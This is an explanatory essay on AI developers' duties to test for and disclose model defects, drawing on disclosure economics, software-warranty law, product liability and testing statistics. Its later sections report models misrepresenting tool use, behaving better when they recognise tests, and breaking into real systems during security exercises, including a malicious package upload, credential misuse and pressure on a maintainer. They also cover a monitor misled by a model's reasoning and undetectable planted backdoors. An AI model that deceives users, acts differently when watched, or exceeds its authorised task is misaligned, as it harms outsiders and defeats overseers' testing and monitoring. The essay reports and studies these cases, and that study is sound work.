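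In the original example, where the developer can charge the full value and the test costs 5, a developer under the duty earned 75 by testing and 70 by not testing. Now suppose deployers take silence to mean that the model is sound. A developer that doesn't test can then charge 100, so it would earn less by testing. The Federal Trade Commission had the same worry about blank stickers.

The incentive to test can disappear even when deployers are less trusting than this. The developer stops testing once it can stay silent and still sell the model for more than 75, which happens when deployers put the chance that an untested model is sound above 7 in 12 (the true chance is 6 in 12).

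The result changes if the developer can repair a flaw once it has found it. Suppose a repair costs 10 and makes the model as good as a sound one. Testing is now worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (100 − 10) − 5 = 90.

When repair is cheap, the duty to disclose hardly matters, because the developer would rather fix the flaw than report or hide it. The developer also keeps testing when deployers are fairly credulous, and stops only if they will pay more than 90 for a system whose seller says nothing about flaws. If they will pay 100, the developer stops testing even though repair is cheap.

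Other flaws harm people outside the sale. A model might reject loan applicants unfairly, for example, or help a criminal write convincing fake invoices. Suppose such a flaw does 60 of harm to outsiders if nobody knows about it and 40 if the deployer does, and the model is worth 100 to the deployer either way. A test that costs 5 and finds the flaw half the time saves outsiders 10 on average. But finding the flaw doesn't raise the price, so the developer earns 95 if it tests and 100 if it doesn't.

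| Kind of flaw | Developer tests | No test, deployers price silence correctly | No test, deployers take silence as soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer can partly avoid the harm | 75 | 70 | 100 |
| Developer can repair it for 10 | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Only outsiders suffer | 95 | 100 | 100 |

A duty to disclose test results cannot fix the problem in the last row, where the developer has no reason to test. If bad results would embarrass the developer, the duty gives it a further reason not to test.

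### Suspicious sellers and weak tests

The developer in these examples initially knows no more than the deployer about whether its model is flawed. Bar-Gill and Porat argue that sellers often start out knowing more. Their example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under her foundations but has not hired a surveyor. If she would have to disclose the survey, she may prefer to sell without one and let buyers assume her house is like any other.

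Suppose the developer has seen enough odd behaviour to put the chance of a flaw at 80 percent. If it tests, it can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 63. If it stays silent, it gets the going price for untested models, which may be close to 70 if most of them come from developers with no such suspicions. In that case it will avoid the test, although warning deployers of the flaw would be worth 16 on average. Developers who are confident in their models may instead run tests of little practical use, just to show that they don't suspect a flaw.

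Bar-Gill and Porat find that compulsory disclosure is the better rule in their basic model, but that voluntary disclosure can be better if, for instance, sellers can make improvements before the sale. They also propose a third rule, under which the seller must disclose what she knows only after the contract is concluded. The homeowner can then have the survey done without losing the sale, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to protect the house. The homeowner has more reason to investigate than if she had to disclose before the sale, but less than if she never had to disclose. However, the buyer pays too much for the house, and the law would have to stop the buyer from reselling it without disclosing the water.

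A test may also be too weak to be worth running. If it finds only half of all flaws, a quarter of models will fail and the other three quarters will pass. A third of those that pass are flawed all the same, so a pass raises the model's value only to 80. The developer can then expect

¾ × 80 + ¼ × 60 − 5 = 70,

which is exactly what it gets without testing. *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size (1994)* adds that an imperfect test of quality can sometimes make adverse selection worse.

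Most of these difficulties come from how much buyers will pay when the seller is silent. A seller who has to pay for failures faces a different calculation. Polinsky and Shavell consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Fully compensated buyers don't need to know how risky the product is, so it makes no difference to them whether disclosure is compulsory. In the example, deployers would pay 100 for any model, and the developer would owe them 60 for a flaw nobody knew about or 40 for one it had warned them of. It earns 75 by testing and 70 by not testing, whatever deployers think of silence. It also has a reason to disclose a flaw, since a warning reduces what it owes. The developer would take harm to outsiders into account only if it were liable to them too.

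### Which conditions fit AI deployers

Mandatory disclosure discourages testing in three cases: when buyers overestimate a product whose seller discloses nothing, when the seller captures too little of the information's value, and when she already expects bad news. A weak test makes each of these problems worse.

Deployers, especially small ones, may trust a seller's silence too much. In the experiment with a lemons market for AI, people who had no information about quality relied too much on the systems when many of the systems were poor. A bank with its own technical staff is more likely to ask what a developer tested and to be wary if it gets no answer. But even the bank can ask only about failures it has thought of, and an AI model is more like Grossman's house than his box of apples.

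The cost of testing should deter developers less than it deterred car dealers, because a dealer has to inspect every car, while a developer can test a model once and sell access to thousands of deployers. A test that costs 5,000 comes to 5 per customer if there are 1,000 customers. Spreading the cost this way helps most before release, when the developer can still base its price on the results. *Economic Welfare and the Production of Information by a Monopolist*, which uses drug testing as its example, finds that a firm tests more if it can choose its price after seeing the results. If deployers have already signed up at a fixed price, a good result brings in no more money from them until they renew.

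Developers probably have suspicions that deployers lack, since their staff watched the model during training and used it before anyone else. They also have to rely on imperfect tests, particularly when a model can tell a test from real use. A developer in this position might reasonably expect another test to cost more than it would add to the model's price.

But developers can fix some of the flaws they find or suspect, as several companies did in 2025 when they added safeguards after testing for biological-weapons risks. A duty to disclose is unlikely to discourage developers from testing for flaws they can fix cheaply, unless their customers would have paid full price anyway.

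The same episode is evidence against the bleakest row of the table. The victims of a biological weapon would mostly be outsiders, and few deployers would pay more for a model because its developer had checked for this danger. The companies ran the tests anyway, perhaps because they feared regulation or a public scandal, or because their staff thought it was right. Developers may have much less reason to look for a flaw that does outsiders small harms nobody traces to the model, such as a slight bias against some loan applicants.

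## What counts as a defect in software and in an AI model

Before a seller can disclose its known defects, someone has to decide which faults count as defects. Software almost always goes on sale with errors in it, most of them harmless, and an AI model can give a wrong answer although nothing in it is broken. This problem did not arise in the examples of a developer deciding whether to test, where the model was either sound or flawed and everyone agreed on the flaw once a test had found it, as they would with a worn bearing.

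### A warranty against known bugs

The closest precedent is in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Software Contracts* (2010). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work courts often consult. Section 3.05(b) creates an implied warranty that software has no material hidden defects that the seller knew of when it supplied the software. The warranty applies only if the seller is paid, or has a right to be paid, for the software. The words "as is" can exclude the other implied warranties, but not this one.

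"Principles of the Law of Software Contracts", a *Communications of the ACM* article by the two drafters, Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, explains the terms. A defect is material if it amounts to a material breach of the contract, which roughly means that the buyer does not get substantially what it paid for. It is hidden if the seller knows about it but no testing that the buyer did or should have done would reveal it. The seller has disclosed it once a reasonable user would understand that the defect exists and what it is.

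*Software Contracting* (O'Rourke, 2007), an earlier draft of the Principles, gives the example of a program for preparing construction bids. An internal memo at the software company notes an important bug, but the company doesn't disclose it and disclaims all warranties. A builder who uses the program submits a wrong bid and loses the job. The company has broken the warranty despite the disclaimer. It would not have broken the warranty if the memo had called the bug minor and the company had known nothing more.

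A seller is liable only for defects it actually knows about. Replying to their critics in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, Hillman and O'Rourke (2009) say that negligence in not knowing is not enough. Nor is a seller liable for reported defects it has not had reasonable time to investigate, problems it learns of only after the sale, or problems caused by uses it was unaware of. This standard is close to what the independent car dealers offered in 1979, and narrower than the constructive knowledge standard the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1981.

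Such a rule is most useful if sellers know about many of the defects they ship. Cem Kaner, a professor of software engineering who worked on the project, thought that publishers of mass-market software discover a large proportion of the defects that reach customers, often the vast majority, and intentionally leave them unfixed. Hillman (2010) quotes this view in *Contract Law in Context*, but adds the caution "if this is true". If Kaner is right, software companies know far more about their products' defects than the Commission thought used-car dealers did.

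### The industry's objections

Five days before the ALI's vote, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which promotes the open-source operating system Linux, sent the Institute a joint letter of protest. In the letter, quoted in the trade magazine CIO, they said that buyers already had remedies under misrepresentation and consumer protection laws. Gutierrez (2009), in *Different Business Models, Common Concerns*, wrote for Microsoft that parts of the draft did not reflect existing law and could disrupt a market that worked well. The Linux Foundation (2009) feared needless litigation that would undermine the sharing of technology.

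The drafters replied that the warranty was not new, since contract law already had a duty to disclose and tort law already forbade fraudulent concealment. O'Rourke had been more cautious in the 2007 draft, conceding that under general contract principles a mere failure to disclose may not count as fraud or misrepresentation, and relying on "inroads in the common law". Microsoft's objection therefore had some merit, although courts in several states had already required sellers to disclose serious defects that a buyer could not discover.

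Other critics found the words "material" and "hidden" too vague. Hillman and O'Rourke answered that courts have long decided what counts as a material breach. That is true, but an engineer with 3,000 open bugs has to guess which ones a court would call material.

Companies also wanted to disclaim the warranty. One critic asked why a seller should still be liable if it said that it gave no assurances about defects. The drafters thought a reasonable buyer would take this to mean that the seller was making no promises, and would not suspect that the seller knew the software was largely worthless. They wrote that "disclosure is the disclaimer," meaning that a seller can protect itself by telling the buyer about the defect.

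Mark Radcliffe, a lawyer who has represented software vendors, raised two further worries in CBS News' *Mandatory Software Warranties for Everyone*. A customer might argue that the vendor should have detected a serious bug, and a vendor might be liable when a reseller had configured the software wrongly. The first worry rests on a misreading of the warranty, which applies only if the vendor actually knew of the defect. The second is more reasonable, because the warranty covers users the vendor never dealt with, and it can be hard to tell a fault in a program from a fault in its setup.

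Limiting the warranty to paid software answered much of the open-source objection. But a project might lose its exemption when somebody pays for distribution, and a free program that earns money from advertising might be covered. Kaner told CIO that judges would have to decide case by case how far the warranty extended when a commercial product contains open-source parts.

The Principles become law only where a court adopts them, and no court appears to have adopted this warranty. Its definitions remain untried.

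### When does a company know about a bug?

Kaner supported the warranty but thought its terms needed work. In *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, a blog post for software testers, he asked whether a bug is "known" if nobody can reproduce it. Suppose an accounting program crashes twice in the laboratory and the engineers cannot make it crash again. They know that it crashed, but not why or whether it will ever crash for a customer. The company could reasonably say that it does not yet know of a material defect.

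With an AI model, reproducing a fault means measuring how often it occurs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request may get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. But the developer can send the request 1,000 times and count the wrong answers. If there are five, the developer knows that the model fails on this request about once in 200 tries, so the fault can reasonably be called known even though the developer cannot produce it on demand.

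Kaner also asked whether one customer's report is enough or whether it takes 5,000, and how long the company may spend investigating. The drafters allow a reasonable time without giving a number of days. If a bank complains that a model misreads dates, the bank may only have written confusing instructions. But if the bank attaches the exact request and the developer reproduces the error on its own copy, one report should be enough, because other customers have the same model.

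A company's staff may also know of a limitation without knowing what harm it does. One programmer replied to Kaner that he might notice, while writing a function, that it will fail on text longer than 50 characters, but would have no time to work out which business processes depend on it. Similarly, an AI developer's staff might notice that a model sometimes overlooks the word "not" in long documents, without knowing that an insurer was about to use it to read the exclusions in its policies. It is unclear whether the developer then knows of a material defect, since the defect is serious only for some uses.

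### Does a public bug list inform buyers?

O'Rourke predicted in a draft that publishers would post lists of known defects on their websites to protect themselves. Hillman thought that a website would suffice in some instances and an e-mail in others. Kaner had tried reading the public bug database of Apache, an open-source project, and could not understand many of the entries. They described serious problems in terms of the code, which may have helped the developers, but he could not tell from them what to do or avoid. An entry like that would not count as disclosure under the drafters' definition, because a reasonable user would not understand the nature of the defect.

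A clear list helps only if buyers read it. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tested another of the Principles' recommendations, that sellers disclose their licence terms more prominently, by tracking the visits of 47,399 households to 81 online software retailers. It found that more prominent disclosure made shoppers only about 0.36 percent more likely to view the terms. A firm choosing a model to handle insurance claims has more reason to read a list of defects than a household has to read a licence, but a small firm with no technical staff may still ignore the list.

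Some defects become more dangerous when the seller publishes them. Kaner mentioned security holes, some of which attackers exploit more often after an announcement. A phrase that bypasses an AI model's safeguards poses the same problem. A developer could tell deployers that such a phrase exists and what it makes the model do, without printing the phrase.

### Would the warranty punish testing?

Another reader, Michelle Taylor, told Kaner that companies would respond by testing less and quietly discouraging formal bug reports. A company that tested well would have an intimidating list of known defects, and ordinary consumers would not realise that a long list reflected careful testing. The Commission had a similar concern about blank stickers.

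Kaner called this a common misunderstanding. A company that doesn't test will miss bugs that hurt its reputation and drive up its support costs. Soon after release, it will learn about the bugs from customer calls and magazine reviews and have to disclose them anyway, so finding them before release would usually have been cheaper.

Relying on customer complaints works well for a program that crashes, because the customer will almost certainly notice. It works poorly for a credence good, such as a model that undervalues a rare kind of insurance claim, because nobody may ever report the error. Under the final text, the warranty also depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transfer, so complaints from the first customers protect later ones but give the first customers no claim under this warranty.

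Hillman argued instead that a duty to disclose known defects would not deter companies from learning about the quality of their software, because they inevitably learn about it during engineering. That is plausible for an ordinary program, which programmers have to run and repair repeatedly before it does anything useful. But a developer can finish training a language model without learning how it handles drug doses or Portuguese tax law. The developer has to test for these things separately, so the incentive to stay ignorant is probably stronger for AI than for the software Hillman had in mind.

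### Three kinds of defect

The law of product liability, which deals mainly with people whom defective products injure, distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

| Kind of defect | In a car | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: the product departs from its intended design | One gearbox has a cracked bearing | A damaged copy of the model gives garbled answers |
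| Design: the product matches its design, but the design is not reasonably safe | Every gearbox has a bearing too small for the engine | Every copy gives dangerous advice about drug doses |
| Failure to warn: the seller leaves out a risk that users need to know about | The manual omits that towing uphill ruins the gearbox | The system card omits that the model misreads handwriting |

An engineer can find a manufacturing defect in a gearbox by comparing the part with its drawing. An ordinary program can be checked against its specification in a similar way. If the specification requires a manager's approval for payments over $1,000 and the program processes one without it, that is a departure from the specification, and a programmer can usually find the line of code that caused the error.

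A trained model has no such lines. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a spam filter that develops its own rules for telling spam from ordinary mail after its makers show it examples of both. A large language model's behaviour likewise depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no document lists what each should be. The developer may have a general aim, such as "do not give harmful advice". But if that aim is the specification, every piece of harmful advice departs from it, however rare such advice is and however carefully the developer worked.

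Most faults in a model are therefore easier to describe as design defects. Herbosch makes an exception for bad training data. If the "product" is only the finished model, data is like a material used to make it, and faulty data is like faulty steel, which is a manufacturing defect. If the product includes the training process, the choice of data is part of the design. The difference matters because a maker is usually liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care. Herbosch's analogy is most convincing when the data contains plain mistakes, such as spam labelled as ordinary mail. It is less helpful with text from the web, which contains many errors that nobody put there by accident. He also notes that bad data is not the only cause of wrong answers and that no court has yet settled the question.

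### Three tests of defectiveness

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary, reasonable consumer would expect. The buyer need not understand how the product works or suggest a better one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubts that the test suits AI. People may have no idea how safe a complex system ought to be, or publicity may have led them to expect too much. Australian courts, which use this test, have filled the gap with technical standards, but many uses of AI have no such standards.

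Nguyen also points out that the test can fail when expectations are accurate. In one study he cites, the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for self-driving vehicles as for cars with human drivers. Once everyone knows this, a court may decide that passengers accepted the risk, even if a better sensor would have removed it cheaply. A developer could then reduce its liability by announcing a fault instead of fixing it. Disclosure is meant to have this effect under the ALI warranty, but there the buyer can refuse the product or pay less for it.

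Nguyen prefers the risk-utility test, which many American courts use. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks at a cost smaller than the benefit. Suppose a legal research tool produces 10 million citations a year and invents one in 2,000, or 5,000 a year. An automatic checker that costs $50,000 a year would catch 4,000 of them. If each invented citation wastes $50 of a lawyer's time, the checker saves $200,000, and a tool without it is defective. But if the checker also raises a false alarm over one genuine citation in 100, and each alarm takes $2 of a lawyer's time, its total cost rises to about $250,000. That is more than it saves, so a tool without it is not defective.

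The result depends on figures that the developer has and the buyer usually doesn't. It also depends on what the model is compared with. Herbosch would allow comparisons with a different training method, different data or even a product that uses no AI, provided the alternative keeps what made the AI product valuable. The test covers risks that a developer could have foreseen as well as those it knew about, but it may not cover a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

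The parties to a contract can avoid much of this by comparing the product with what the seller said it would do. Suppose a developer states that its model misreads no more than one invoice in 1,000. Three errors in an insurer's first 1,000 invoices would prove little, because a model that misread exactly one in 1,000 on average would make at least three errors about 8 percent of the time. Thirty errors in 10,000 would be overwhelming evidence that the model falls short. The insurer would not need to know what caused the errors or what the developer knew. This makes departure from stated performance the easiest of these tests for a deployer to use, but it applies only if the developer has said how well the model performs.

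Deployers also have reason to care about contracts because product liability law may not cover their losses. Australian law, for example, covers injuries and damage to goods that people normally buy for personal use, but a deployer is more likely to lose money or customers. Contracts and new statutes could still use the tests to decide when a deployer should get a refund.

### An invented citation

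Herbosch argues that a wrong output is not by itself a defect, because AI systems are inherently imperfect. If a law firm's AI tool cites a court case that does not exist, whether the tool is defective may depend on how the vendor sold it. Lawyers can reasonably expect a tool advertised for legal research to check that cases exist, and the vendor can connect it to a database for that purpose. A general-purpose model used to draft a letter is less able to check, and its vendor probably promised less. The same made-up citation could therefore be a defect in the research tool but not in the model underneath it.

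The ALI warranty would depend on what the vendor knew and what it told the firm. If the tool invents one citation in 2,000, a lawyer who checks 50 of them before buying has only about one chance in 40 of finding a false one, so the fault is probably hidden. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" discloses that errors exist but hardly what they are. If the notice instead states that about one citation in 2,000 refers to no real case, she learns what the errors are and can decide whether to check every citation.

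### One failure in 100,000 requests

An insurer that sends a model 250,000 claims a year will see such a failure two or three times. If it tries the model on 1,000 old claims first, it has a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. The developer, which may handle that many requests from all its customers in minutes, is much more likely to know about it.

The seriousness of a fault depends on what happens when the model fails. Kaner asked whether a rare crash is more material in a heart monitor than in a word processor, and surely it is. Yet the test in the drafters' definition is whether the buyer got substantially what it bargained for, and an insurer whose model handles 99,999 claims in 100,000 correctly probably did, even if the one mishandled claim costs it $1 million. A duty to warn fits this case better. Nguyen cites an Australian decision that failing to warn of serious but rare risks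 may make a product defective.

An average failure rate can also hide a defect. A model might fail at random once in 100,000 requests, or it might fail on every insurance claim written in Maltese, if such claims make up one request in 100,000. The overall rate is the same, but an insurer in Malta would find the second model useless. A developer that reported only the rate would not have told that insurer about the defect.

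### A fault in one configuration

Suppose a county builds a voter helpline on a language model, using the developer interface that lets other organisations build products on the model. The helpline often gives voters the wrong registration deadline. The model's developer replies that its own public chatbot, which runs on the same model, has safeguards that are inactive in the developer interface.

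The missing safeguards may explain the errors if the public chatbot gets the deadline right, but not if it gets the deadline wrong just as often. The county might reasonably have expected a model with the same name to answer as well as the public chatbot. The developer could hardly call the helpline an unforeseeable use, since it offers the interface for customers to build such things. Whether the product was defective would depend largely on whether the documentation listed the missing safeguards and explained how to replace them.

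The answer changes if the county caused the errors itself, for instance by telling the model to rely on a voting guide from 2022. This case is similar to Radcliffe's badly configured reseller. To check whether the county's instructions caused the errors, someone could put the same questions to the same version of the model twice, once with those instructions and once with the developer's recommended settings. If the model is wrong only under the county's instructions, it probably has no defect of its own, although the developer should warn other deployers if the county's mistake is easy to make.

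### A behaviour that some buyers want

A security company may want a model that writes working attack code to test its clients' networks. A bank using the same model in a customer chatbot would be alarmed to discover this ability. The two buyers disagree about which model is better, as the wholesale dealers did about rough cars, so it makes little sense to ask what an ordinary buyer expects.

Disclosure settles most of the problem between the developer and its customers. If the developer tells both the bank and the security company what the model can do, the bank can block the behaviour or choose another model. The developer might also leave the ability switched off unless a customer asks for it and passes a check. If that would only slightly inconvenience the security company, a model without such a switch could be defective under the risk-utility test even though every buyer knew what it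 did. The people whose computers a criminal might attack with that code haven't signed a contract or read the system card, but a court applying the test can weigh their losses against the security company's convenience.

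## What an AI developer can find out before release

A developer cannot warn a bank that its model writes working attack code unless someone has noticed that it does. Before release, the developer may have found a defect, or may have missed one that an affordable test would have revealed. Other defects appear only in use, because they are very rare or depend on circumstances that nobody reproduced in the laboratory. Still others would not show up in any available test.

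| State of the defect | Example in a model that sorts insurance claims |
|---|---|
| Found | Tests showed that the model misreads handwritten dates |
| Findable at reasonable cost | The model undervalues claims in Portuguese, and the developer never tried any |
| Findable only in use | The model fails once in ten million claims |
| Not findable with any available test | The model behaves well whenever it recognises a test |

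A seller has actual knowledge only of the defects it has found. A duty to inspect can also cover defects that an affordable test would reveal, if someone can specify in advance which tests the developer should run.

Developers sometimes find serious defects before release. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No deployer bought the model, so none needed a warning. But a model that meets its developer's internal standards may still have faults the developer knows about.

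### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a developer sends its model *n* requests and nothing goes wrong. If the model really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the tests, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

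A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If deployers use the model a million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

One failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit from 300 a day to about 470. The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every bad answer. If they catch only half, the limit is 600 a day when they find no failures.

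The tests must also be a fair sample of real use. A developer who takes 100 insurance claims and rewords each one 100 times has closer to 100 tests than 10,000. If the tests leave out a language used in 1 percent of real claims, the model could pass every test and still fail on all 10,000 of those claims each day.

The same arithmetic applied when engineers began to put software in charge of aircraft controls, where the target for catastrophic failures was about one in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Combining several separately written programs does not solve the problem,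 because they may fail on the same inputs, and showing that they don't would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is, and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Good evidence about how the engineers built it can improve those odds. But 1,000 hours of testing could justify confidence in a billion hours only for someone who was nearly convinced before the testing began. Both papers show that tests alone cannot prove aircraft software safe to that standard, not that the software is unsafe.

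An AI developer has an advantage over the aircraft engineers because it can run a million short tests in a reasonable time. But choosing the tests is difficult because a language model accepts any text, whereas flight software receives readings from a fixed set of sensors. Deployers also use the model in ways its developer never considered.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can build realistic tests from what people asked its previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Another model then grades the new answers to forecast how often particular behaviors will occur. After release, OpenAI counts those behaviors in real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

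The method forecasts common faults fairly well. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also compares the replays with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Among faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while those tests did so in 7.

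For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every fault would be as common as in the previous model predicted fault rates about as well overall as replaying conversations did, because many rates had hardly changed. Replaying conversations was more useful for the faults whose rates had changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might remove.

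Calculator hacking is an example of a defect that can be found at reasonable cost. It first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later applied their method to that release, using conversations OpenAI already had. Had the method been in place, OpenAI could have found the fault before release and would have needed only some computing time to do so.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a fault at that threshold would still occur five times a day on average. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

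A deployer should also ask whose conversations the developer replayed. The main study excluded conversations with a file attached, conversations in ChatGPT Enterprise, and conversations through the interface that businesses use to build their own products. If an insurer sends scanned claim forms through that interface, its conversations are excluded for two reasons, and the forecasts may not hold for its work.

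### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Engineers use a few decades of river levels to estimate the worst flood to expect in a century, with a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models. A tester estimates how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each of many requests, even if the chance is tiny. The riskiest request in a large sample is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and the tester extends that trend to even larger samples. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the riskiest of 10,000 does so once in 1,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million requests will produce a harmful answer about once in ten tries.

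*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested such forecasts on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the set of test requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways. It forecast the worst risks among 70 percent of these 7,725 versions from the other 30 percent, and found the forecasts reliable.

Those results are encouraging for a developer whose customers will keep making the same kinds of requests. The 2026 forecasts relied on a random split, which makes the two groups of requests alike, and the 2025 work did not cover changes in the kind of request. Extreme value theory can help a developer estimate how bad the worst of the next million ordinary claims will be, but it is little help when an insurer starts using the model for something new.

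### Tests that the model recognises

The statistics so far are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see about one failure per 1,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

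Models can often tell tests from real use. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into the two groups, it labelled almost all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Replaying real traffic can therefore help developers test a model without it recognising the test, at least for ordinary chats.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a developer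 could have safely ignored test recognition when measuring how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but could have badly underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by doing the same.

Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests and publishes some of the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that recognising a test influenced at least one of the model's choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the choices differed. A deployer can learn from the card that good test results may overstate how well the model behaves, but not by how much.

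Testing could miss some defects even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Cryptographers have proved that a malicious trainer can plant a fault that no efficient testing of the model's answers will reveal. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures are possible, which is widely believed but unproved.

### The break-ins that Anthropic's audits missed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a practice machine and was told it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

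In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the whole environment was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was not.

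Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would have had a 97 percent chance of revealing the problem. The audits could have been a hundred times larger and still missed it, because what they lacked was the right scenario. (The 82 percent is probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, since the program that ran the test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.)

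It is hard to say whether Anthropic already knew of this defect. Earlier system cards had described milder versions, including a model that argued itself into price-fixing in a business simulation and another that went looking for users' credentials. Anthropic knew that its models sometimes reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and acted recklessly, but not that one would attack strangers' computers for hours. Under a standard of actual knowledge, it probably did not have to disclose this defect. Under a standard of constructive knowledge, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have concluded from the milder cases. A judge who had seen the 82 percent figure might struggle to answer that without hindsight. The Federal Trade Commission had a similar fear about judges in cases involving careless car dealers.

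Anthropic also had a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Staff found the other version, which lacked this training, much more usable. Anthropic released that version, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks that omitting the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The decision looks defensible on the evidence available at the time, but deployers could not have judged that because they did not know about the other version.

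Anthropic's first search of its own records covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found nothing else as serious. From January to August, Anthropic had a record of the break-in, apparently without anyone there realising it, so it is hard to apply a rule that depends on what a seller "knows".

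Explaining a defect can take longer than finding it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. A deployer who relied on the July account might have thought it only needed to configure the system correctly.

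Such behaviour can also be hard to detect in use. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Other safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products would have blocked the attack.

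### What the British replay added

*Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute states that no real-world harm resulted.

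Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had thought it unnecessary to tell a model with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. Although AISI specialises in testing dangerous abilities, it was as surprised as the developer had been. Cyber Daily quotes its admission that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

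AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the notes the model kept on its progress, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

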